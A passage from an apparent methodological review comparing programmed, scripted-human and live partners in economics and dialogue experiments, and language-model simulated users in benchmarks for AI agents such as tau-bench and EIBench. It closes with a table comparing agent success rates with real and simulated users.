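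Offers to people were thus 86 cents above the equilibrium. Replacing the person with a robot removed only 27 cents of this, and teaching removed the rest. By this reckoning, a little under a third of the excess came from concerns about the other person and the rest from limited reasoning. Johnson and colleagues drew the same conclusion in less exact terms. They also recorded which amounts people looked at on the screen. Untrained subjects did not look at the sums for the different rounds in the order that backward induction needs, or for long enough. This evidence matters because someone who understands the game perfectly well might still make a generous offer to a robot out of habit.

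What subjects learned also affected how they later played with people. March writes that playing with the robots had a lasting effect, since subjects stayed closer to the equilibrium when they later bargained with one another. In the published version of the paper, however, Johnson and colleagues (2002) connect the change to training in backward induction. When trained subjects bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up at about $1.68, halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11. The robots may have given people useful practice, but the published summary gives no reason to think that playing with them would have had this effect without the training. Experimenters should still be careful when the same subjects play with programs first and people second, since what subjects learn from the programs may affect the later results.

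### What people expect of other people

Someone may also act oddly because they expect others to. In *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, Fehr and Tyran (2000) used programmed players to study this with money illusion, the tendency to think in sums of money instead of what the money will buy.

Their subjects set prices in groups of four. Each player's real earnings depended on their own price, the average price of the other three, and the money supply. Partway through, the experimenters announced that they were cutting the money supply to a third, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 18 to 6. Nothing had changed in real terms, so players who understood this could have cut their prices at once and earned as much as before. But a player did best by staying fairly close to the others' prices, so anyone who expected the others to adjust slowly had good reason to adjust slowly too.

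The 130 subjects were in one of four conditions. Their payoff tables were either in real terms or in nominal terms, which they had to divide by the others' average price to find out what they had really earned. Their three partners were either people or programs. The programs always made the best reply, and the subject had a sheet showing how they would respond to every possible price, so there was nothing to guess. In the first round after the cut, average prices were above the new equilibrium by these amounts:

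| Partners | Real payoffs | Nominal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0 | 2.0 |
| People | 3.1 | 7.1 |

When subjects played against programs with real payoffs, everyone adjusted immediately, so the game itself was not too hard. Nominal payoffs alone caused an error of 2.0, which came from the fifth of subjects who misjudged their own best price. Human partners alone caused an error of 3.1, because people were unsure whether the others would move to the new equilibrium. These two effects add up to 5.1, but the error with both human partners and nominal payoffs was 7.1. The extra 2.0 arose only when people with nominal payoffs had to predict what other people with nominal payoffs would do.

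The gap widened in the next round, when nominal tables raised prices by 0.4 among subjects facing programs and by 5.2 among those facing people. Human groups with nominal tables lost 26% of their potential earnings over the first ten rounds after the cut, compared with just under 14% for groups with real tables. Fehr and Tyran might have concluded that most individuals are badly confused by money if they had used only people, or that money illusion hardly matters if they had used only programs. They needed both to find that a few people's mistakes, and other people's expectation of those mistakes, could delay a whole market's adjustment.

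Petersen and Winn (2014) disputed this reading in a comment on the experiment. They built on the same design and found no evidence that people preferred high nominal payoffs to high real ones, though participants did lean towards high nominal payoffs when choosing among prices whose real payoffs were equally good. Petersen and Winn attributed most of the slow adjustment to the difficulty of the task. Fehr and Tyran (2014) replied that this misinterpreted both sets of data, because prices adjusted much more slowly after a fall in the money supply than after a rise. Programmed partners let researchers see how much of an error depends on other people, but not what a subject was thinking while reading the table, which is mostly what this dispute is about.

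Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa (2017), in *It is not just confusion!*, asked a similar question about price bubbles. In their experimental market, each unit of an asset paid 12 units of currency in each of ten periods and was then worthless. Its true value therefore started at 120 and fell by 12 each period, and everyone had a table showing this. People in such markets still tend to trade at prices far from the true value, perhaps because they don't understand the table, or because they understand it but doubt that others do. Hanaki explains on the LSE's business blog that a rational trader with such doubts may behave as if confused.

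Seventy-two subjects traded in markets of six people. Another 101 each traded with five programs, and knew that the programs always bought and sold at the true value. March reports that mispricing fell by half with the programs, but with five of the six traders following the true value, the price had to follow it too, whatever the human thought. Akiyama and colleagues instead compared the forecasts that subjects made before trading began. The median forecast error was 58.3% of the asset's average value in the human markets and 31.5% in the markets with programs. On this evidence, confusion accounts for 54% of the median error in the human markets and uncertainty about other people for 46%.

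The split was different for people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Among those with perfect scores, the median error was 57.0% with people and 18.3% with programs, so about two thirds of the error with people came from uncertainty about others. Among low scorers, the errors with people and with programs did not differ significantly, although these groups were small (25 and 27 people). Good and poor reasoners therefore probably made errors for different reasons, which could not be seen in the human markets alone because their errors there were about the same size.

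Telling subjects that the programs traded at the values in the table may have revealed the answer. March warns that subjects sometimes take a program's strategy as a hint about how to play and copy it. If that happened here, some subjects who forecast well had only copied the table, and the experiment underestimates confusion. Even so, the typical forecast was off by nearly a third.

Programs have not always had this effect. In several auction experiments that March reviews, people bid much the same against programs as against other people, so mistaken ideas about rival bidders probably did not cause their departures from equilibrium. These results make the positive findings easier to believe, because they show that the comparison does not always point to other people as the cause.

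### The gain in precision and what it costs

A scripted partner also makes an experiment cheaper, because partners who differ from one another add variation to the scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores on a test have a variance of 1 from differences between subjects, 1 from differences between partners and 2 from everything else. If 100 subjects each meet a different partner, the standard error of the average score, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true average, is

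√((1 + 1 + 2)/100) = 0.20.

If every subject meets the same partner, the partner's variance disappears from the comparison between subjects, and 75 subjects are enough for the same precision:

√((1 + 2)/75) = 0.20.

The experimenter has saved a quarter of the subjects. But the second figure is only the error in estimating how people do with this partner. Someone who wants to know how people do with partners in general has tested one partner out of all those possible, and that partner may be unusually easy or hard. With n subjects spread evenly over m partners, the standard error for the general claim is

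√((1 + 2)/n + 1/m).

With 75 subjects and one partner this is 1.02, about five times as large as it looked. Adding subjects hardly helps, since even 10,000 of them leave it at 1.00. Only more partners reduce it, as the figures for 100 subjects show:

| Number of partners | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error for partners in general | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

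Psychologists have long known about this problem in another form. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticised studies of language that tested many people on a short list of words and then drew conclusions about words in general. Their statistics allowed for the chance that other people would respond differently, but not that other words would give different results. Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" because the analysis treats the chosen words as fixed, as if there were no others. In *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), Tal Yarkoni argued that the mistake is much more widespread and also applies to tasks, experimenters and laboratories. One of Yarkoni's examples is a large replication in which many laboratories tested whether describing a face makes it harder to recognise. All of them showed participants the same video, so the result may be specific to that video, however many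 people watched it.

A programmed partner, like each of Clark's words, is one of many the experimenter could have used. The experimenter can write several programs, and the table suggests that even ten would be much better than one. But ten programs by the same author are not a random sample of any population, and they are certainly not a sample of people. The formula gives the right error only for the population the partners come from.

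The problem is smaller for experiments that compare two conditions, as most in this section do. If the same program appears in both conditions and raises everyone's score by 1 point, the extra point cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one average from the other. But if the size of the effect differs between partners, that difference doesn't cancel. Testing with a single scripted partner is therefore misleading unless the treatment works equally well with every partner, and the experimenter can't tell whether it does from results with only one partner.

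### When the noise was part of the mechanism

Market experiments show what can go wrong. In a posted-offer market, sellers announce their prices and buyers then decide in turn whether to buy. Economists studying sellers often replaced the buyers with programs that bought at any price below the good's value to the buyer, because they saw human buyers as only a source of noise.

But human buyers sometimes refuse a high price even when they would gain by accepting it. March concludes from the experiments that even occasional refusals can change the outcome substantially, because sellers come to expect them and adjust their prices. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good costs the seller 4 and is worth 10 to the buyer. Selling at 9 earns a profit of 5, and selling at 7 earns 3. Programmed buyers accept either price, so the seller should charge 9. If human buyers always accept 7 but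 refuse 9 more than 40% of the time, the seller earns more by charging 7. An experimenter who used only programs would find that sellers charge high prices, because the experiment would leave out the refusals that keep prices down.

Markets with advertising gave a similar result. Aggressive advertising by sellers had little effect on prices when the buyers were programs, but led to large departures from the equilibrium when the buyers were people.

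Of the 31 noise-reduction studies, 19 did not compare programs with human partners. Some of them may have removed only noise, but their results can't confirm it. The four experiments on confusion, bargaining, money illusion and bubbles are more convincing because each had human partners in one condition and programs in another.

Defenders reply that some experiments don't need human partners. In their 1985 study of predatory pricing, Isaac and Smith used programmed buyers because nearly all the hypotheses they wanted to test assume that buyers will accept any price that benefits them. Human buyers who broke this assumption would have made the test unfair to the theory. If sellers don't behave as predicted even with ideal buyers, that is strong evidence against the theory. This is a good reason to use programs, but it limits what a successful prediction means. If sellers do behave as predicted,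 the experiment shows only that the theory describes sellers who face such buyers. A regulator who wants to know whether a real firm could drive out its competitors also needs to know how often real customers refuse to buy.

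## The case for live partners: what conversation loses when one side follows a script

In the market experiments, programmed buyers never refused a good price, so the experimenters could not observe the refusals that keep prices down. Supporters of live partners think something similar happens in most experiments on conversation. What a speaker says next depends on whether the listener has nodded, frowned or asked a question, and those responses depend on what the speaker has just said. Messick wanted to remove this mutual influence to measure one side cleanly. Many people who study dialogue want to measure the influence itself, and a script removes much of it.

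### Understanding as joint work

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, compare conversation to a piano duet. The pianists have to play the same piece, but they also have to start together, agree on how loud the loud passages are, and adjust to each other's tempo. If one part were a recording, the other pianist could still play but would have to do all the adjusting. Clark and Brennan add that nobody can even begin without a great deal of common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that both partners hold and take each other to hold.

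Common ground grows as people talk. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe a speaker who chooses words to suit the common ground so far, and a partner who uses it to interpret them. Once both accept that the partner has understood, the new information joins the common ground. Grounding is the process of reaching the point where both believe the partner has understood well enough for their present purposes.

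Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, illustrate this with a real exchange. Alan asks Beth whether she was there when "they erected the new signs". Beth asks which signs, Alan explains that they were little notice boards showing people where to go, and Beth says no. Beth had to notice that Alan was speaking, make out his words, understand which signs he meant, and consider answering. Any of these steps can fail, and each has its own repair, such as "pardon?" or "which new signs?". Beth's final "no" shows Alan that the earlier steps succeeded, since she could hardly answer a question she had not heard.

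Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) contrast a conversational model with a "literary model", in which the speaker alone controls the process and the listener has no more influence than a reader. A partner who reads from a full script comes close to this, because nothing the listener does can change the next sentence.

Clark and Krych tested how much the exchange between partners matters by having Stanford students build Lego models. One student, the director, had a finished model of six to eight blocks and told another, the builder, how to copy it. Twenty-eight pairs built ten models each and could talk as much as they liked. For half the pairs, a low barrier hid the builder's blocks from the director. Ten more directors recorded their instructions, and ten builders later worked from the tapes, which they could pause and rewind.

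Pairs who could talk made errors in 4% of models when the director could see the blocks and in 5% when the barrier hid them. Builders who worked from tapes made errors in 39%. Letting the director see the blocks mainly saved time, cutting the average from over three minutes a model to a minute and a half. A builder could hold a block above the place where it might go, and the director would confirm or correct the placement, often by changing a sentence halfway through. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference.

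The builder who used the worst tape got all ten models wrong. Clark and Krych gave the same tape to a second builder, who got nine wrong, so the fault probably lay in the instructions. The director had apparently not noticed that they were inadequate, because there was no listener to show confusion. A tape is an extreme case, though, because it can't answer any questions, while most scripted partners can answer some. The experiment shows what people lose when they can't interact at all, but not how much of that a good script could preserve.

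### Cooperation, and taking part

Grounding builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 proposal that people interpret each other by assuming that everyone is contributing what the conversation needs at that point. Grice called this the cooperative principle and divided it into maxims: say as much as the purpose requires and no more, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. A driver who has run out of petrol and hears that there is a garage round the corner will assume that it is probably open, since the remark would otherwise be useless.

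Listeners draw conclusions from what a partner leaves out and how the partner phrases things. A scripted partner may break Grice's maxims of conversation without the experimenter intending it, for example by volunteering nothing, as the MindGames program does, or by asking about something it has just been told. The subject may then look for a hidden meaning or stop assuming that the partner is cooperating, and in either case the experimenter is no longer studying ordinary conversation.

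But Grice's principle doesn't by itself require a live partner. Clark and Krych call Grice's account "unilateral" because the speaker expects the listener to cooperate in interpreting a remark but designs the remark alone. A careful experimenter could write a script that follows every maxim. The stronger objection to scripts comes from grounding, because an experimenter can't know in advance which of the partner's remarks a given subject will misunderstand.

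The "second-person" argument goes further. In *Toward a second-person neuroscience* (2013), Leonhard Schilbach and colleagues argued that people understand others in a fundamentally different way when interacting with them than when only watching them. They were mainly criticizing research on the social brain, in which volunteers had mostly looked at other people without being able to affect them. Unlike an observer, someone who takes part can ask a question, see the other person react and be drawn into the exchange emotionally. Moore and colleagues made a related criticism of the Sally-Anne task, in which the child only watches.

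In line with this, Clark and Krych cite a finding that people who overhear a conversation misunderstand more of it than the person being spoken to. This doesn't prove that overhearers use a different mental process, because they are also listening to remarks that the speaker designed for someone else. The second-person argument is less decisive for tests with scripted partners, because the subject does take part and can ask questions and get answers. The partner, however, has no stake in the exchange and responds only as far as its script allows.

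### Why experimenters use confederates

Researchers who study dialogue know all this, but many still use confederates. Kuhlen and Brennan reviewed their reasons, and several are practical. Using a confederate halves the number of people to recruit, and no session fails because one of two volunteers didn't turn up. A confederate can also produce, on demand, behaviour that rarely happens naturally. Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, for example, needed a group of people who would all give an obviously wrong answer.

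Experimenters also use scripted partners because people can word the same thing in so many ways. Researchers once tried to list the ways of asking which programmers work for department managers, and stopped counting at 7,000. To compare the same grammatical construction across fifty speakers, an experimenter may need a confederate to prompt for it.

Whether to use a confederate also depends on what the researcher thinks a partner does. Some think a listener mainly has to be there, so that the speaker feels like talking. Others think people plan and interpret speech from their own point of view and allow for the partner only later, if something goes wrong. A third group thinks partners automatically prime each other's words and grammar. A confederate would be adequate under any of these views. A confederate is a serious risk only under the collaborative view, which holds that partners build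 meaning together.

This makes the dispute harder to settle. Researchers who think the listener's needs matter little have good reason to use a confederate as the listener. But a confederate who has heard everything before needs little from a speaker, so the method can produce the result their theory predicts. The opposite bias is also possible, because Brennan helped develop the theory of grounding and ran some of the experiments that her review with Kuhlen defends.

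Kuhlen and Brennan's review identifies four ways in which a confederate can distort an experiment. A biased confederate knows the hypothesis and reveals it through tone, posture or pauses. Such cues have made horses seem able to read and do arithmetic. A covert confederate pretends to be an ordinary volunteer, perhaps by arriving late or making deliberate mistakes, and some subjects notice the pretence. An over-informed confederate, whom they call a "know-it-all", knows more than the role allows. A scripted confederate may sound wooden, and can't rephrase a remark that the subject has misunderstood. In survey interviews, for instance, people understand the questions more accurately when interviewers are allowed to leave the script to explain them.

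Kuhlen and Brennan consider secrecy the least important of these for ordinary dialogue. They would rather a subject know that the partner works in the laboratory, and correctly believe that the partner can't see the pictures, than have a partner who seems to be another volunteer but behaves like someone who knows the answers. They add that concealment can backfire, because people told to hide information are more likely to give it away.

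### Listeners who had heard the story before

The best evidence that an over-informed partner can change a result comes from two experiments on storytelling. Both asked whether speakers adapt to what a particular listener knows, which is hard to show. Galati and Brennan (2010) point out that when people repeat themselves in shorter form, the change suits both sides, because the speaker has rehearsed the phrase and the listener needs less help to recognise it. It is therefore unclear whose needs produced the shortening. Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, called for tighter rules of evidence. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to give the listener needs that differ from the speaker's.

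In 1987, Brown and Dell had subjects retell stories to a listener in which a character uses a tool. As Kuhlen and Brennan recount, the tool was sometimes typical, such as a knife for a stabbing, and sometimes odd, such as an ice pick. The listener either had an illustration that showed the tool or had no illustration. A speaker who adapts to the listener should take more care to mention the ice pick when the listener can't see it.

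Speakers mentioned odd tools more often than typical ones, and earlier in the sentence, but they mentioned the odd tools just as often when the listener had a picture. Brown and Dell concluded that speakers first say what comes most easily to them, which happens to suit listeners in general, and only afterwards make corrections for the particular listener.

The listeners were two confederates who heard the same stories in 80 sessions and soon knew them better than the storytellers did. Brown and Dell neither controlled nor measured the confederates' reactions, although these seemed natural at the time. If the confederates nodded a little early or never looked puzzled, speakers may have sensed that these listeners needed no help, with or without a picture.

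Lockridge and Brennan (2002), in *Addressees' needs influence speakers' early syntactic choices*, repeated the experiment with listeners who really were hearing the stories for the first time. When the listener had no picture, speakers were more likely to mention an odd tool and to do so early, in the same clause as the verb. They were also more likely to introduce it as new information, as in "an ice pick" instead of "the ice pick". This suggests that speakers can take a listener's knowledge into account while still planning the sentence. Later researchers, including Do, Papafragou and Trueswell (2022), cite the result as evidence that speakers adjust to the needs of the person in front of them.

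Kuhlen and Brennan describe the two procedures as virtually identical apart from the listeners, which makes this the most persuasive of the comparisons between confederates and naive partners. But the experiments were run fifteen years apart, and neither randomly assigned speakers to a confederate or a naive listener. Finding an effect in one experiment but not in another is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference. The comparison also does not show what the speakers were responding to. They may have realised that the confederates were experienced, or they may have responded to small reactions without being aware of it. Other work cited in the review makes the second explanation plausible, since people tell stories less vividly to a listener who is secretly busy with another task.

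If Kuhlen and Brennan are right, Brown and Dell's speakers were adapting accurately to listeners who already knew the story. The experimenters would then have misread this as a failure to adapt because they assumed that a listener without a picture lacked the information.

However, speakers don't always make such adjustments, even for real listeners. *Speaker-centred syntax in dialogue* reports an experiment on word order in which speakers put things they already knew about near the start of the sentence, whether or not the listener knew about them too. The experimenters suspected that they had restricted the listeners too much, so they ran a second version in which listeners could interact more freely, and they found the same pattern.

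### Two eye-tracking experiments with opposite conclusions

A second pair of experiments concerns listeners. If a speaker mentions something that could be either of two objects, does a listener who knows the speaker can see only one of them still consider the other? Keysar and colleagues (1998) concluded that listeners do, because they begin from their own point of view. Hanna and colleagues (2003) concluded that listeners take the speaker's view into account from the earliest moments. Both experiments tracked where subjects looked and used confederates as speakers.

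In the experiment by Keysar and colleagues, the subject and the confederate could both see a picture, such as an airplane. An instruction over headphones drew the subject's attention to another picture, such as a bird, which the confederate apparently knew nothing about. The confederate then asked, "Its wings, what color are they?" Subjects took longer to look at the airplane when the hidden picture also had wings. In the experiment by Hanna and colleagues, a confederate told the subject how to arrange shapes on a display. Some instructions could apply to two shapes, one of which only the subject could see, and subjects were more likely to look at the shape they could both see.

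The two experiments differ in so many ways that a table is the easiest way to compare them:

| | Keysar and colleagues | Hanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answering questions about pictures | Arranging shapes |
| Who the speaker seemed to be | Another volunteer | A laboratory assistant, which was true |
| What the speaker really knew | Heard the secret instruction and knew which questions were ambiguous | Didn't know what the hidden shape was |
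| Just before the critical remark | Headphones directed attention to the hidden picture | No such instruction |
| Main result | Slower to look at the shared object | Looked more at the shared object |

Kuhlen and Brennan suspect that the speaker's knowledge caused the difference in results. The confederate in the earlier experiment listened in on the headphones to time the question, and may have asked ambiguous questions slightly differently. Keysar and colleagues checked the length of the pause before the question and found no significant difference, but they couldn't check every feature of the voice.

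Kuhlen and Brennan also argue that secrecy can't explain the results. The subjects who kept track of what their partner could see were the ones who knew the partner was a laboratory assistant, even though they might well have assumed that an assistant knows everything and stopped keeping track. The argument is reasonable, but it works only if nothing else in the table had a larger effect in the other direction. The headphone instruction could easily have had one, because someone who has just been told to look at a bird may find it hard to ignore birds, whatever they believe about the speaker.

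We therefore cannot tell from this pair whether over-informed confederates make listeners look self-centred. The two results may not even conflict, since a listener can prefer the shared object and still be slowed by the hidden one. Kronmüller and Barr (2015), in *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension*, interpret the work of Hanna and colleagues in much this way, as evidence that common ground has only a partial influence.

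The later experiment also counts against the strongest version of the case for live partners. Subjects knew that its confederate was an assistant, and the assistant spoke from a prepared script, but subjects still took the assistant's point of view into account. People can evidently adapt to a scripted partner in at least some of the ways that interest dialogue researchers, as long as they are right about what the partner knows.

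### The same words, live and recorded

The most direct test of live exchange concerns the names people settle on as they talk. If two people have been calling an odd shape "the tent", both will expect to keep calling it that. Psychologists call such an agreement a conceptual pact.

In *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003), Metzing and Brennan had subjects arrange unusual objects with a confederate until the two had settled on names for them. The confederate then left the room, and either the same confederate or a different one came in and used the agreed name or a new one. A new name slowed subjects down when it came from the original partner but not when it came from a new partner, presumably because the new partner hadn't agreed to any names. Grice's principle would predict this, since a cooperative partner who suddenly drops an agreed name probably means something else.

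In 2009, Brown-Schmidt ran three similar experiments in which subjects knew the speakers were experimenters. In the first, 48 subjects agreed on names with one experimenter, then heard either that experimenter or another use them. Subjects looked at the right picture sooner when the familiar name came from the person they had agreed it with, and the difference appeared within about 200 to 600 milliseconds. Brown-Schmidt then removed the subjects' speech from recordings of these sessions and played them to 48 new people. They also understood familiar names faster than new ones, but it no longer mattered who was speaking. When another 32 subjects talked with live experimenters, it mattered again.

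This seems to support the case for live partners, because the recorded sentences were the same ones that had produced the effect. But the editing changed more than one thing. The new listeners couldn't interrupt or ask questions, they heard remarks meant for someone else, and they heard only half of each conversation. Kronmüller and Barr note that recordings in other experiments were designed to make sense without any exchange, whereas these were excerpts from one. The effect might have survived if the recordings had been easier to follow.

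Kronmüller and Barr also combined data from ten experiments on agreed names, including Brown-Schmidt's three, and concluded that "interactivity provides a poor explanation" for the differences between their results. Some live experiments had not found the advantage for familiar names from the same partner, while an experiment that used only recordings had. A further study found no difference between people who had taken part in agreeing the names and people who had watched on video.

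Barr had a stake in the outcome, as a co-author of several studies on the other side, but the combined data are informative. The early advantage for the original partner appeared in eight of the ten experiments. Four of the ten used live exchange, and all four showed it. Of the six that used recordings, four showed it and two didn't. This leans slightly towards live partners, but with two exceptions among ten experiments, both would fall among the six recorded ones a third of the time by chance alone:

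(6 × 5)/(10 × 9) = 1/3.

Ten experiments are too few to show that live exchange matters, and also too few to show that it doesn't.

Kronmüller and Barr estimate that between a third and a little over half of the effect of an agreed name has nothing to do with who is speaking. They suspect that even the early advantage for the same partner reflects memory for a voice and not an understanding of what that person knows. If so, a recording should preserve that advantage, because the voice is the same, so it is puzzling that Brown-Schmidt's recordings didn't. In *Partner-Specific Adaptation in Dialog* (2009), Brennan and Hanna argue instead that people can adapt to a partner's perspective quite early when they have some reason to think about what the partner knows. Kronmüller and Guerra, in *Processing Speaker-Specific Information* (2020), still described the mechanism as a matter of debate.

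### What live partners cost

Live speech is also less uniform than recorded speech. Bock (1996) explains that researchers who study sentence production can't easily control what prompts a sentence, and find it even harder to measure the resulting variety fairly. Kronmüller and Barr add that a live speaker never says a phrase exactly the same way twice, and that this variation makes small effects harder to detect. A live speaker who has to break an agreement about what to call something also knows that this is slightly rude, and may hesitate or change tone. A recording can avoid this because the speaker doesn't have to know how the experimenter will use it.

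Statistics are another difficulty, because partners who react to each other don't give independent results, as in the public goods groups. If the scores of partners have a correlation of r, then N people tested in pairs are worth only

N/(1 + r)

independent people when the experimenter estimates an average. With 60 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is 40. Kuhlen and Brennan point out that newer statistical methods can allow for this dependence, so it is no longer a good reason to use a confederate. But the methods don't create extra data. If the experimenter is interested only in speakers, 60 recruits provide just 30 of them, while with a confederate as the listener all 60 could speak.

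The comparison changes if the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about listeners in general. With the same invented variances as in the earlier calculation, the standard error is 1.02 for sixty speakers who share one confederate and 0.37 for thirty speakers who each talk to a different volunteer. The live design is much more precise for this purpose, as long as the volunteers resemble the listeners of interest.

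### Scripting only the critical moments

Kuhlen and Brennan don't recommend giving up confederates. They think scripts are suitable when the experiment concerns reactions to something rare, such as an unusual grammatical form or a group that insists on a wrong answer. They also think it safer to script a partner who takes the initiative. Someone who gives instructions or asks prepared questions can say much the same thing to every subject without seeming odd. A listener's part is mostly nods, glances and short replies that depend on what the speaker has just said, and few experimenters try to script it. When a confederate has to listen, Kuhlen and Brennan suggest a task in which the confederate really needs the information, such as putting objects in an order that only the subject knows.

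One compromise is to script only the few remarks on which the result depends. Metzing and Brennan's confederates talked freely with the subject and could answer questions, but the name they used for the critical object was fixed. They read it from a booklet that also showed where the objects went, so subjects had an innocent explanation for why their partner kept looking down. In another experiment, on cooking, the confederate had a recipe card.

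Partial scripting controls the critical words and leaves the rest of the conversation unscripted. But a confederate who improvises between the scripted remarks can still leak the hypothesis, and will be familiar with the task by the fortieth session.

Experimenters can sometimes do without a confederate by controlling what two ordinary volunteers know or see. To study inattentive listeners, they can secretly give a real listener a second task instead of asking an actor to look bored. Mori and Arai studied conformity by secretly showing one member of a group a different image from the rest, so that the majority sincerely gave an answer that looked wrong to that person. Well-chosen materials can also lead volunteers to use the wording an experimenter needs. In two experiments that Kuhlen and Brennan cite, 50% of the sentences were usable when the experimenter needed a complicated grammatical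 construction, and 99% were usable when the experimenter needed simple phrases such as "the red square".

A confederate can also follow rules instead of a script, choosing each reply based on what the subject just said. This works better in text than face to face, because the experimenter doesn't have to plan gestures, glances or the exact timing of each reply. But Kuhlen and Brennan warn that such a conversation is only as natural as its rules, and that much of what people do when they talk is too subtle or too poorly understood for anyone to write rules for it in advance.

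## The case for lifelike simulated partners

Supporters of lifelike simulated partners think they avoid the problems of both simple programs and live people. The programmed buyers in the market experiments never refused a good price, and live speakers never say a phrase the same way twice. A lifelike simulated partner behaves as people do, with the refusals, vague answers and changes of mind that a naive-rational program lacks. Because it is software, it also costs little, does not get bored and is available in thousands of copies. If the subject is an AI model too, the experimenter can stop a conversation halfway, copy it and try a different reply.

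A simulated partner may be useful even if it imitates people imperfectly. If it is too polite to every AI system, the extra politeness may cancel out when the experimenter compares the systems. The experimenter could then use it to screen many systems, and only the few that did best would need to be tested with people. Whether this works depends partly on how the experimenter builds the partner. The three main ways are replaying human choices, training a model on human play, and asking a language model to act as a person.

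### Replaying what people chose

*Matching in the large* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) used recorded choices to study how school systems assign students. Each student in the experiment submits a ranked list of four schools, and a fixed procedure allocates the places. Under deferred acceptance, students can do no better than list the schools in their true order of preference. Under the Boston mechanism, a student who lists a popular school first and fails to get in may lose a safe place at the local school, and so may do better by misreporting. Theorists make predictions about markets with thousands of students, far more than a laboratory can hold.

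Jiang (2015), in *Essays on Matching and Market Design*, describes the method in an earlier version of the study. People first played in groups of 4 or 40. Other subjects then each played with 39 programs. Each program copied a choice that a person had made in the same round, with the same preferences and the same place in the queue for schools. Subjects knew where the programs' choices came from, and they behaved much as people had in the groups of 40. The experimenters then had each subject play with 3,999 such programs.

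When groups grew from 4 to 40, more people told the truth under deferred acceptance and fewer did under the Boston mechanism. Jiang reports that the further increase to 4,000 had no effect on behaviour, but the 2018 article reports that it led people to make the most profitable choice, given what the others chose, more often. Both may be right, because telling the truth and making the most profitable choice are different measures.

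The check with 39 programs was fairly small, with only 40 subjects per procedure. In Jiang's analysis, comparisons between groups of this size have a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a modest difference between human and programmed partners could have gone unnoticed. The largest market is also less varied than its size suggests, because each block of 100 programs drew on just two recorded choices. The people who made those choices were in groups of 40, so the experiment relies on the assumption that they would have chosen the same way among 4,000.

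Replay suits this game because students submit their lists without seeing anyone else's. It would fail in a conversation, as the taped instructions did in the Lego experiment.

### Training a partner on human play

A simulated partner that has to react must be able to choose what to do in situations that nobody recorded. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a model to imitate people playing a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They used the model as a partner to test AI agents that had learned the game by playing with copies of themselves.

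These agents did very well with copies of themselves. With the imitation human, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with it. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker. Tests with the imitation correctly predicted which kind of agent would cooperate better with people, but exaggerated the difference.

Researchers kept using these partners. *BCR-DRL* (2024), for example, tested new agents with models cloned from the same human data. Others found that a pool of artificial partners can leave out ordinary preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with a varied pool of partners that all tried to score well. The pool included no partner that preferred tomatoes, and when the agent met one that wanted to cook only tomato soup, it ignored this preference and spoiled the soup with onions.

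Studies using Overcooked have therefore also tested agents with human players. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people, on the grounds that people adapt to their partners unpredictably. Only one agent scored above the average for playing with an expert human. In *CooT* (2025), each participant played 21 games, one with each of seven agents in each of three kitchens.

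### Asking a language model to play a person

Most recent tests use simulated users. The experimenter gives a language model a persona and a goal, and hides both from the AI agent under test. The simulated user and the agent exchange messages until the user ends the conversation or reaches a limit, and the experimenter then scores the outcome.

Tau-bench tests customer-service agents with a simulated customer who may want to return an order or change a flight. The agent can search and edit a database but has to follow the company's policies. It succeeds if it leaves the database in the one correct state and its messages contain all the information the customer needed (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). SOTOPIA, a test of social skill, instead gives its characters social goals and scores how well they achieve them.

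*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can comfort someone, resist pressure, repair a mistake or build rapport. The simulator that plays the user also scores the conversation. After each reply, it updates two numbers between 0 and 100, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the relationship. Each scenario has a starting value, a success value and a failure value for both numbers.

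Suppose a user's anger starts at 80 with a success value of 30, and the relationship starts at 15 with a failure value of 0. If anger ends at 55, it has moved halfway towards success, which scores +0.5. If the relationship ends at 10, it has moved a third of the way towards failure, which scores -0.33. With equal weights, the total is 0.08. A language model decides how much each reply has changed the user's mood, so this score is less exact than a score in MindGames.

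Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) found in *Is this the real life?* that having one model write both sides of a conversation, though simpler, gives misleading results. Models did better when one model could see both sides' private information, and struggled when each side knew only its own. People rarely know a stranger's private goals, so success with access to both sides' information is weak evidence of how a model would do in ordinary conversation. o3 had similar trouble in the hidden condition of MindGames.

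Tau-bench and EIBench avoid this by using separate models, but a simulated user can still know too much because it has its whole brief, and it often reveals more than a person would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites later work that found a "curse of knowledge" in simulated searchers and pupils.

### How simulated users differ from people

The clearest way to check a simulated user is to replace it with a person and keep everything else the same. Seshadri and colleagues did this with tau-bench, and so did Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. Like the human targets in MindGames, the participants in both studies were playing a role. They acted as customers but had no real refunds to seek.

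| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 40 in each of nine groups (22 in one) | 451 |
| Tasks | 18 retail | 165 retail and airline |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated users | 50%, by choice of tasks | Up to 77.8%, depending on the simulator |

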